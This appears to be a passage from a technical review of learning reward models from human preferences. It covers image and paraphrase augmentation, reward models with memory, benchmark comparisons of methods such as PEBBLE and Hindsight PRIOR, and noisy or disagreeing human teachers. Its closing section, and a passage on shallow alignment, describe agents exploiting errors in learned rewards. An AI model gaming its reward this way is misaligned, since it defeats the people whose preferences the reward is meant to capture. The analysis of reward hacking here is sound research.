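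The program compares each frame with the previous one and makes a *mask* $M$, which is 1 for every pixel that has changed and 0 for the rest. It then blurs part of the frame with a *Gaussian blur*, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Blurs of different strengths give several copies of the same clip.

The copies serve two purposes. They become extra training pairs with the original answer, as in SURF, and they also enter an *invariance loss*,

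$$\mathcal L_{\text{inv}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\lVert \hat r(\text{clip})-\hat r(\text{copy}_i)\big\rVert,$$

where $k$ is the number of copies, $\hat r$ lists the predicted rewards of all the steps, and the double bars denote the length of the difference between two lists. The total loss is the cross-entropy plus 0.6 times this term. Suppose the model predicts rewards of (1, 2, 0) for a clip and (1, 1.2, 0.6) for its only copy. The difference is (0, 0.8, −0.6), which has a length of 1, so the copy adds 0.6 to the loss.

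*A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls training on altered copies implicit regularisation and adding an invariance loss explicit regularisation. The invariance loss is stricter because it penalises any change in a step's reward between the original clip and its copy, whereas an extra training pair only requires the model to predict the same winner. A model that gave every state the same reward would have zero invariance loss, so the loss works only together with the human labels.

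Verma and Kambhampati tested the method on three tasks with a scripted teacher. They used 1,000 labels each for driving an underpowered car up a hill and making a four-legged robot walk, and 10,000 for sweeping a puck into a goal with a robot arm. The method outperformed PEBBLE on all three tasks, with the largest gains early in training. They describe the study as preliminary, and they did not compare the method with cropping or test the extra pairs and the invariance loss separately.

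It is also unclear which pixels the program blurred. The text explains that the blur should fall on the unimportant ones, but the printed formula is

$$I\odot(1-M)+G(I)\odot M,$$

where $I$ is the frame, $G(I)$ is the blurred frame and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Since $M$ is 1 where something moved, the formula blurs the moving robot and leaves the background sharp. To match the text, $M$ and $1-M$ would have to change places.

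The mistake probably came from earlier work. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) uses a similar formula correctly, because its mask marks the region to blur. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Guan, Verma and colleagues print the formula in the same form, but their mask marks the *relevant* region. Their text and example image show the rest of the frame blurred, so the mistake may be only in the notation. If the program did follow the formula, it trained the reward model to ignore fine detail in the moving parts, and the gains need a different explanation.

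Guan and colleagues had people mark the relevant objects while rating an agent's actions as good or bad. Blurring everything else helped the agent learn, but blurring or cropping images without regard to their content did not, and on some tasks it made the agent worse. This supports the idea that an augmentation needs to preserve the parts of the image that matter for the task.

Using movement to identify the important parts of an image takes less human effort than marking them by hand, but it is less reliable. In the sweeping task, the goal stays still, so the mask treats it as background, even though the puck's position relative to it determines success. If a camera follows a walking robot, the floor changes in every frame, so the mask treats it as important.

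### Paraphrases and shortened responses

For a language model, a paraphrase is the natural counterpart of a blurred image. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models still rank responses the same way after changes in wording that should not affect the meaning or ranking. They altered an existing test in 28 ways, including paraphrasing and adding typing errors or extra quotation marks, and accuracy dropped sharply even for leading reward models.

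One alteration showed that the reward models relied on formatting. In the original mathematics questions, the correct solution always gave its final answer in a box, and the wrong one always gave it under a heading. Swapping the two formats could lower a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

They then trained a reward model in three ways: on the original data, with paraphrased responses as extra examples, and with a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table shows how often, in per cent, each version preferred the right response.

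| Questions | Original data: before / after alteration | Extra examples: before / after | Penalty: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

The penalty gave the best accuracy on altered questions in every category except safety, where both forms of augmentation made the model worse. It also somewhat lowered accuracy on the original questions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the original scores partly reflect overfitting, and the formatting test supports this. The model trained with the penalty was also better at picking the best of 64 responses, according to a language-model judge. But the judge was the same model that had written the paraphrases, so a test with human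 judges would be more convincing.

Paraphrases can change what a person would prefer, for instance by making a clumsy response elegant. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) therefore distinguishes edits that should affect the preference from edits that should not. A language model identifies five qualities that matter and rewrites responses to improve or worsen them, which gives new pairs with a known winner. It also writes neutral pairs. After filtering, the training set is about 3.5 times as large as the original 60,000 comparisons. The accuracy of the new labels depends on how well the language model identifies the qualities that matter.

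Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a counterpart to temporal cropping in *Shallow Preference Signals*. They cut off the end of every response and trained reward models on the rest, keeping the original human or machine labels. On one dataset, accuracy was 75.9% with full responses, 76.4% with the first 40% of each response, and 69.9% with the first 25%. On another, keeping only the first half raised accuracy from 66.0% to 72.2%.

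The labels usually still hold after this cropping, but the researchers warn that this leads to shallow alignment, in which training improves test scores and the opening of a response but neglects the rest of it. A response can begin with a clear plan and end with a wrong answer, just as a robot can approach the drawer smoothly and never close it. If such responses are rare in the test, a reward model that judges only openings will still score well.

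## What if the human's judgement depends on more than the current state?

Most of the robot reward models described so far rely on the *Markov assumption* that the reward for a step depends only on the current state and action. Under this assumption, a robot that puts down a cup earns the same reward whether or not it has washed the cup, unless the state includes that fact.

A person watching a whole clip may care about the order of events, tire of a movement the robot repeats, or forgive a clumsy start because of a good ending. One such pattern, which psychologists call the *peak-end rule*, is that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines a separate preference for every possible history, so a person can value the same plan differently after a traumatic past than after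 a happy one.

### A before B

Suppose a robot moves clockwise around a loop of four places: room A, the north hall, room B and the south hall. A person wants it to visit A before B, and compares two clips:

- Clip 1: A, north hall, B, south hall.
- Clip 2: B, south hall, A, north hall.

The person picks clip 1. But both clips contain the same four states, each with the same action, so any Markov reward gives them the same return. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives each clip a 50% chance of being preferred, and the loss stays at 0.69 per answer no matter how many answers the person gives.

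Adding one bit to the state solves the problem. The bit $m$ is 1 if the robot has already visited A and 0 otherwise, and the robot gets a reward of 2 for being in B when $m=1$. Clip 1 now has a return of 2 and clip 2 has a return of 0, so the predicted chance of the right answer rises to 88%. The pair $(s,m)$ is a *history-augmented state*, and the reward is Markov again in this larger set of states.

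Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that their formula treats people as indifferent to when things happen in a clip, and suggested discounting later rewards as an alternative. Discounting could also distinguish the two clips, by making A worth more the earlier it comes, but it could not express that B counts only after A.

### Stacked frames and learned memories

The simplest memory is a short stack of recent observations. In the 2017 Atari experiments, the reward depended on the last four. Unlike a single frame, a few frames can show which way a ball is moving, but they cannot show that the robot visited A a minute ago. For longer histories, Christiano and colleagues suggested a *recurrent* network, which updates its memory at every step.

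Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, developed this idea. They write the return as

$$G=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t),$$

where $h$ is the memory and $\delta$ is the rule for updating it. The program learns both $R$ and $\delta$. In the example above, $h$ would be the bit $m$, and $\delta$ would set it to 1 when the robot enters A. The networks are *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), in which learned gates control how much of the old memory to keep at each step.

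Early and colleagues tested the method on five tasks whose rewards depended on information missing from the state. In one, an agent earned reward in a treasure zone only if it had first collected a key, but the state contained only the agent's position. The table shows the mean squared errors on this task.

| Reward model | Error in returns | Error in step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
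| LSTM, predicts the return from the final memory | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, predicts each step's reward from the memory | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| The same, with the current state and action as extra inputs | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The first LSTM predicted returns best, but its step rewards were almost as inaccurate as those of the model without memory. Remembering the key is therefore not enough to solve credit assignment. The last model was the best overall. Its memory was only two numbers, and a plot of them clearly separated having the key from not having it.

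The labels in these experiments were much more informative than human comparisons, because a program gave the exact return of each trajectory. The researchers also swapped some labels at random. On nearly every measure, the last model still outperformed the memoryless one until at least 30% of the labels were swapped. They left human labels and pairwise choices for later work.

Memory can also help when the agent cannot observe part of its environment, such as whether a door is locked. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) defines the reward on a *belief state*, which lists the probability of each hidden condition given everything the agent has observed and done. Computing these probabilities requires a dynamics model, so errors in that model distort the learned reward. The paper bounds this distortion by comparing the beliefs that the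 true and learned models produce from the same history.

### Preference Transformer

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, replaced the recurrent memory with a transformer, which can look back at every earlier step of a clip. They also dropped the assumption that every step counts equally. Their model scores a clip by

$$\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,$$

and puts this score into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the return. The reward $\hat r_t$ depends on all states and actions up to step $t$. The weight $w_t$ depends on the whole clip, including later steps, and the weights add up to 1. Hindsight PRIOR also takes weights from a transformer's attention, but its reward still depends only on the current state and action.

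The agent trains on $\hat r_t$ without the weights, which can reverse a preference. Suppose two three-step clips have rewards of (5, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and the weights in both are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The weighted scores are 1.5 and 2.1, so the model predicts that the person prefers the second clip. But the agent maximises the unweighted sum, which is 10 for the first clip and 3 for the second, so it favours the first.

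Kim and colleagues tested the method on fixed datasets of recorded behaviour. They answered between 100 and 1,000 queries per task themselves, each comparing two three-second clips. Each row of the table shows an average over four tasks, with eight runs per task. Scores for the arm are success rates in per cent, while the others are scaled so that 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 that of an expert.

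| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | No memory | LSTM | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged "ant" in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.3 |
| Hopping and walking | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

When a scripted teacher answered instead of humans, the memoryless model's score for hopping and walking rose from 62.4 to 79.6, about the same as Preference Transformer's 80.1. The scripted answers follow a Markov reward, so experiments with them can hide how much assuming a Markov reward lowers performance.

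The human answers often differed from the scripted ones, but not always because of history. In one pair, the scripted teacher preferred an ant that was closer to the goal, even though it had flipped over. A robot's current state normally shows whether it is upside down, so a better Markov reward could have captured the person's objection.

The double backflip is the clearest case for giving a reward model memory. A hopper had to rotate twice in each jump, so the reward model had to track the number of rotations. An agent trained on Preference Transformer's rewards learned the double backflip with 300 human answers, while an agent trained on a Markov reward failed.

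### How much of the gain comes from memory?

Part of Preference Transformer's lead came from comparing it with a weak version of the memoryless model. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) retrained the memoryless model on the same human answers for the eight hopping, walking and arm tasks, with careful tuning and cropped clips. This raised the model's average score from 67.6 to 83.7, above Preference Transformer's 79.2. The paper did not test the mazes, where Preference Transformer had its largest lead.

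*Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected answers from about 100 crowd workers and compared the two kinds of reward model using three learning algorithms. The table shows the averages for IQL, the algorithm Kim and colleagues used.

| Tasks | No memory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| Ant in a maze | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| Robot hand | 49.3 | 54.1 |

The transformer had the higher average in all six combinations of these task groups with the other two algorithms. Its lower average in the first row comes from a single hopping dataset, on which it scored 22.7 against 87.1. Each figure comes from only three runs, so one dataset can easily change the ranking.

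*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) also found that agents did worse with Preference Transformer's rewards than with memoryless ones. The paper plots both rewards for a hopper that fell after 712 steps. The memoryless reward changed with the jumps, landings and fall, while the transformer's reward barely responded to them and repeated a pattern every 200 steps.

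The researchers suspect that clip length caused this. The transformer had trained on 200-step clips, while episodes could last 1,000 steps. If it receives the whole episode at once, it has to handle positions that weren't in its training data. If the program cuts the episode into 200-step pieces, the memory resets with each piece. A robot that visited A in the first piece would then get no credit for reaching B in the second.

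In 2026 the reported gains from memory were large again. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a memoryless model with *PrefMMT* (2024), a transformer that processes states and actions separately before relating them to each other. The comparison used Uni-RLHF's crowd answers for walking, hopping, running and the mazes, and answers from ten people for the arm.

| Tasks | No memory | PrefMMT | PrefMoE |
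|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, hopping and running | 60.7 | 77.4 | 84.3 |
| Ant in a maze | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Robot arm | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

But the memoryless model may again have been weak. On the six datasets in the first row, Uni-RLHF's memoryless model averaged 81.2 with IQL, the same algorithm Yuan and colleagues used. That is higher than PrefMMT's 77.4 and close to PrefMoE's 84.3. On one large maze, Uni-RLHF reported 49.9 for its memoryless model, while Yuan and colleagues reported 6.4 for theirs.

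PrefMoE and PrefMMT both have memory, so memory doesn't explain why PrefMoE does better. PrefMoE contains four sets of layers, called *experts*, that each produce a reward, and another network sets how much each expert counts for a given clip. This lets one expert reward a stable gait while another rewards speed. With answers from only ten people, the two methods performed about equally well on walking, hopping and running, and PrefMoE moved ahead as the number of people grew. Using several experts therefore addresses disagreement between people rather than how a person judges a sequence.

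### The agent needs the memory too

If the reward depends on the past, the policy needs the same information about the past to earn it reliably. Suppose a robot starts at a junction between A and B, returns there after each visit, and has time for two visits. It earns a reward only if it goes to A and then B. A policy whose only input is the robot's current location has to choose A with the same probability $p$ both times, so its chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. With the bit $m$ as an extra input, it can succeed every time.

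The missing bit also makes learning harder, because visiting B sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, for no reason the agent can observe.

Early and colleagues therefore use the LSTM to give the agent a reward at every step, and also add the LSTM's memory to the agent's state. Agents that received the *true* reward but no memory did poorly. Those that used the best LSTM came closest to agents with the true reward and the true hidden information, and outperformed them on two tasks. In one of these, a spacecraft had to spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover. Only agents trained with the best LSTM reliably learned to hover.

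Kim and colleagues gave their agents no memory in the main experiments, and the agents still did well, which suggests that most of the benchmark tasks don't require it. They then gave the agents some history by adding the reward predicted for the previous step to the state. The average score fell from 49.3 to 37.8 in the mazes and from 83.7 to 76.9 in hopping and walking. They suspect this happened because the learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for Markov problems. The test was also limited, because one number may not be enough to work out where the robot has been.

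### What a larger state costs

Each bit of memory doubles the number of states. A grid of 100 cells has 200 augmented states with one bit and 102,400 with ten. Many more reward functions can then fit the same answers.

In the loop example, the person's choice of clip 1 fits all of these rewards equally well:

- +2 for being in B after visiting A;
- +2 for being in the south hall after visiting A;
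- −2 for being in B before visiting A;
- −2 for being in the south hall before visiting A.

Each reward gives clip 1 a lead of 2 points, but the rewards can lead to different behaviour. Under the third reward, an agent that can stand still loses nothing by never going to B. Ruling out the wrong rewards takes more varied comparisons or a stronger prior. The experiments above mostly compare models with the same number of labels, so they don't show how many extra labels a model with memory needs.

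The clips also have to be long enough to show both A and B. If they are ten seconds apart, a three-second clip can't show their order. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per comparison but less useful per frame. Beyond a certain length, the time people needed to judge a clip grew roughly in proportion to its length.

Memory also makes cropping less safe. If cropping removes the first step of clip 1, the clip no longer shows the visit to A that made the person choose it. *Inverse Preference Learning* describes cropping as inapplicable to reward models with memory.

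A strong prior can limit the memory to a few possibilities. A *reward machine* is a small diagram of stages, with rules for moving between them and rewards attached to the moves. For A before B, two stages are enough: "A not yet visited" and "A visited". *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) learns such machines from preferences between sequences and from queries about whether a proposed machine is correct. It describes each step by a symbolic state like PRIOR's, which someone normally has to define. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes this requirement in small grid worlds, but it learns from an existing policy's behaviour instead of from preferences.

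A reward model with memory can also learn a person's biases. If someone rates holidays by the peak-end rule, an agent that plans holidays to earn high ratings may spend most of the budget on the last day. Early and colleagues leave open whether the agent should do this or weight every day equally. They argue that the reward model has to represent the bias either way, because an agent can correct for a bias only if the model separates it from the person's experience of each day.

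## Do the improvements add up, and do they hold with real people?

Many of the robot papers build on PEBBLE and report an improvement on it, but they use different tasks and numbers of answers, so their figures are hard to compare. In 2024, Verma and Metcalf ran five methods under the same conditions. Their own method, Hindsight PRIOR, divides a clip's predicted return among its steps according to how important each step seems. SURF trains on cropped clips and on labels from the reward model, and RUNE gives the agent a bonus for going where its reward models' predictions differ. MRN (Meta-Reward-Net) checks how well the agent's estimates of future return predict the human answers, and adjusts the reward model to improve those predictions.

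| Method | Meta-World (six arm tasks) | DeepMind Control Suite (three walking and running tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight PRIOR | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| PEBBLE | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| SURF | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| RUNE | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| MRN | 0.55 | 0.53 |

A scripted teacher that made no mistakes answered the queries, and every method got the same number of answers on a given task. Each score is an average over five runs. It compares an agent's performance throughout training with that of an agent trained on the true reward, so fast learning counts as well as final skill. An agent that failed for the first third of training and then matched the true-reward agent would score 0.67.

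On the arm tasks, SURF, RUNE and MRN did no better than PEBBLE, even though SURF had beaten PEBBLE on all six arm tasks in its own paper. Hindsight PRIOR had the highest score on every arm task, but its lead in walking and running is less certain. SURF scored higher than Hindsight PRIOR on the two-legged walker (0.66 against 0.60), and PEBBLE scored slightly higher on the four-legged one. The Hindsight PRIOR paper reports a significant lead over every other method, but its p-values for walking and running correspond to nine observations, though there were only three tasks. Counting each task once gives a p-value of about 0.2 for the lead over PEBBLE.

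Verma and Metcalf also designed the winning method. They took the settings for the competing methods from the original papers, which is fair, but they left out REED, which Metcalf had helped develop.

### Other comparisons give a different order

The table below shows two more comparisons. Metcalf and colleagues tested REED in 2023 on five walking, running and arm tasks, with two label budgets per task and ten runs. Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR in 2025 on six arm tasks with five runs. The 2023 scores are averages over training, and the 2025 scores are final success rates.

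| Method | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 0.46 | 53% |
| SURF | 0.55 | not tested |
| RUNE | 0.46 | 60% |
| MRN | 0.57 | 54% |
| The researchers' own method | 0.64 | 97% |

MRN's 0.57 may be too high because it includes one of two entries that were probably swapped in the REED paper. Swapping them back would lower MRN to 0.52, below SURF. RUNE matched PEBBLE in 2023, was slightly behind it on the arm tasks in 2024 and was ahead of it in 2025.

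The ranking of methods can also depend on the number of queries answered. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) compared PEBBLE, RUNE and QPA, which asks only about recent behaviour, on a task where a point has to cross a square. PEBBLE did best of the three and QPA worst with four queries, but their positions were reversed with ten. In a maze, QPA rose from last of the three with eight queries to first with 20. Results varied widely between the five runs, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

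Five runs are often too few to show whether a change improves an algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of a standard set of Atari games in which comparing five-run averages made a change with no benefit look like an improvement about half the time. The error rate may differ for simulated robots. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) adds that rankings of algorithms change with their settings, the environment and the length of training.

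Each of these four comparisons favours the method its researchers proposed. Only Verma and Metcalf's includes Hindsight PRIOR, so the later studies neither confirm nor contradict its first-place result.

Simulation results also poorly predicted performance on a real arm. In Ni and colleagues' door-opening test, every method succeeded at least 95% of the time in simulation. In 20 attempts on the real arm, SENIOR combined with MRN succeeded 85% of the time, PEBBLE 50%, RUNE 40% and QPA 30%. The last three differ by only a few attempts, but all three did much worse than in simulation.

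### When combining methods helps

Verma and Metcalf also added SURF to Hindsight PRIOR. The combination beat PEBBLE and SURF, but it gave no real gain over Hindsight PRIOR alone. This test is fairly broad because the combination included a simple version of all four kinds of improvement. The practice period and the selection of uncertain queries came from PEBBLE, the cropped clips came from SURF, and the structural prior came from Hindsight PRIOR.

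A likely reason is that attention weights and cropping both make the reward model less likely to assign reward to the wrong steps of a clip. Once one method has corrected most of these errors, few remain for the other to correct.

The benefit of a better reward model is also limited. Luu and colleagues found that a plain reward model needed only about 50 to 100 answers to match the true reward on recorded walking and hopping data, and about 1,000 on arm tasks. Beyond that point, even an effective second label-saving method can hardly improve the score.

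Combining methods that fix different problems can improve results by more than the sum of their separate gains. Suppose a robot arm finds the drawer in half of its training runs, and the reward model independently learns to recognise an open drawer in half of them. If the arm succeeds only when both happen, it succeeds in 25% of runs. Fixing either problem alone raises this to 50%, a gain of 25 points, but fixing both raises it to 100%, a gain of 75 points.

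In Ni and colleagues' results, RUNE alone raised PEBBLE's success rate by 7 points and MRN alone raised it by 1, but together they raised it by 17, to 70%. RUNE changes where the agent explores and MRN changes how the reward model learns, so they may well fix different problems. On the door-opening task, however, the combination succeeded only 42% of the time, compared with 60% for either PEBBLE or RUNE alone.

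A good prior can also partly replace exploration. Cao and colleagues added their starting rewards to PEBBLE, SURF and MRN, and all three then learned from less data. Their method skipped PEBBLE's practice period. A starting reward that draws the arm towards the object already produces clips worth comparing, so practice would probably help their method less than it helped the original PEBBLE.

### Teachers that make mistakes

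The scripted teacher in most of these experiments always prefers the clip with the higher true return. Lee and colleagues built the benchmark B-Pref in 2021 to test methods with less reliable teachers. Its general teacher prefers clip A with probability

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_A-G_B)}},\qquad G=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ of a clip with $H$ steps. The perfect teacher has an infinite $\beta$ and $\gamma=1$. Five other teachers each differ from it in one way:

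- A noisy teacher has $\beta=1$ and often gets close comparisons wrong.
- A careless teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the right one is.
- A short-sighted teacher has $\gamma=0.9$, which gives recent steps more weight. The last ten steps of a 50-step clip then carry about 65% of the total weight.
- A teacher that skips questions gives no answer if both clips earn too little.
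- A teacher that allows ties calls two clips equal if their returns are close.

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, with ten runs each. PEBBLE did better in most cases. Both methods did fairly well when the teacher was perfect, skipped questions or allowed ties, but often did poorly with noisy or careless teachers. On the four-legged walker, skipping and ties gave better results than perfect answers, possibly because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips teaches the reward model a difference that hardly exists.

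*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that PEBBLE's performance in B-Pref drops by 20% when one answer in ten is wrong. The size of the drop is less surprising given how much information errors remove. An answer can carry 1 bit if it is certain to be right, but at most 0.53 bits if it has a 10% chance of being wrong, and 0.28 bits if the chance is 20%.

Hindsight PRIOR handled wrong answers better in a test on opening a window. Verma and Metcalf made 10%, 20% or 40% of the answers wrong, and their method beat PEBBLE at every error rate. With 20% wrong answers, it beat PEBBLE trained on only correct ones. This is plausible because the attention weights come from a world model that learns without human labels, so wrong answers cannot corrupt them. But the window task was one of the method's best, with a score of 0.55 against PEBBLE's 0.40 when all answers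 were correct. On the door-opening task, its lead was only 0.03, so wrong answers might have erased it. Verma and Metcalf did not test the other methods with wrong answers.

Driss and colleagues simulated a person who has to choose between clips that look alike, and who answers at random if the clips' returns differ by less than 5% or 10%. Their method, PB², is meant to avoid such pairs by training three agents together. The first is trained only on the learned reward. The other two also get a bonus for visiting states that distinguish them from the other agents, but only while their return is at least 90% of the first agent's. The simulated person then compares clips from different agents.

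Testing only with a perfect teacher would have missed the main benefit of PB². With a perfect teacher, it did about as well as QPA on walking and running. With the 10% threshold, its return on the two-legged walker was about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE.

Most of these simulated mistakes are random, which makes them easier to handle than many human ones. If a simulated teacher flips one answer in ten at random, the right answer is still the more common one over many queries. But if a person never notices that the robot has spilled coffee, all their answers about spills are uninformative or misleading, and asking more often does not help.

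### Human answers compared with scripted ones

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers on the robot tasks were 50% to 100% as efficient as scripted ones, so 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 scripted ones. On the Atari games, human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer scripted answers, which equates 5,500 human answers with about 3,300 scripted ones. The researchers suggest that human answers were less efficient because contractors made mistakes and those labelling the same run may have judged by different standards. These ratios are rough because each human result came from a single run.

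Human answers can also be better than scripted ones. On the four-legged "ant", they gave significantly better results because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The benchmark's own reward included a similar bonus, but it was less useful. Similarly, in 2026 Luu and colleagues used human answers for one set of recordings of a hopping robot because scripted answers did not work there, even in large numbers.

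A scripted teacher differs from a person in more than its greater reliability. Its answers follow a hand-written reward, which can be a poor guide for learning. When experiments score agents on that same reward, a person's reasonable preference for something else also counts as an error.

Recent studies with real users are small, and they test different things:

- The user study in *CRED* had 25 participants, all aged 20 to 39 and recruited on a university campus.
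- *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) had ten people with at least a year's experience of reinforcement learning compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs. They used each interface for 21 minutes and rated the group version as more efficient and more useful, but the paper says the sample was too small to claim statistical significance.
- Cao and colleagues' test had only five volunteers.

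None of these studies compares Hindsight PRIOR, SURF and RUNE using human answers. Verma and Metcalf, Ni and colleagues, and Driss and colleagues all ranked methods with scripted teachers, so we do not know whether any of their rankings would hold with people.

### Behaviour that people cannot judge

A method that learns from fewer answers still depends on those answers being right. In Qbert, the short clips were confusing and may have led people to give wrong answers. Longer clips of Atari games were often easier to judge because they gave more context.

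Some facts do not appear in a clip. The standard rewards for the 2017 robot tasks penalised large torques, the turning forces at the robot's joints. Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because people cannot see torques in a video. That made the experiment fairer, but people judging clips of a real robot would still be unable to see it straining its motors. Choosing different clips would not help, and cropping a clip would only add copies of a judgement made without that information.

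The PB² results are more recent evidence that hard comparisons harm learning, although they come from a simulated teacher. Choosing clips that differ more helps when clips are hard to compare because they look alike, but not when the person doesn't know enough to tell which behaviour is better.

### People who disagree

Suppose 60 out of 100 people strongly prefer a fast robot and 40 strongly prefer a smooth one. A single Bradley-Terry reward model learns that the fast clip wins 60% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.4 points of return. It would learn the same lead if all 100 people slightly preferred the fast one. In the first case, a fast robot seriously disappoints 40 people, while in the second, hardly anyone minds which robot they get.

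More answers make the estimate of 0.4 more precise, but they do not distinguish the two cases unless the program records who gave each answer. A query selection rule based on predictive entropy can also waste effort by repeatedly choosing such pairs, because it treats a prediction of 60% as uncertainty that more answers could reduce.

In 2026, Zhou and Biyik got poor results with a crowd's answers, which they blamed on such disagreement. They designed their method for a single person and left groups to later work. PrefMoE tries to represent different tastes with separate experts, but the agent still has to act on some combination of them.

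### Agents that exploit errors in the reward

The agent looks for behaviour with a high predicted reward, so it tends to find behaviour that the reward model overrates. Suppose 1,000 behaviours are equally good, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the model will overrate the behaviour with the highest predicted reward by about 3.2 points. Halving the errors, which might take four times as many labels, would only reduce this to about 1.6 points.

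Luu and colleagues found such an error on their real robot arm. A reward model trained on five human answers correctly gave high rewards to a successful attempt at lifting a banana, but also to part of a failed one. Their method for adding labels fixed this error. Label-saving methods can therefore reduce the problem, but an agent that trains for long enough may still find errors in places the labels don't cover.

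Even a perfect copy of the scripted teacher's reward can be exploitable. In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025), an agent learned to open a door from program-generated labels. Its return was the highest of the methods tested, but its success rate was relatively low. The paper attributes this to the benchmark's imprecise, hand-written reward. A reward model that reproduced this reward exactly would have the same fault, and measuring only return would make it look successful.

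Christiano and colleagues collected answers throughout training and found that someone who keeps watching the agent can reject unwanted behaviour when it appears. Methods that save labels therefore need care. If the answers run out early, the agent continues to optimise a fixed reward model, and nobody sees the new clips that would reveal its mistakes.
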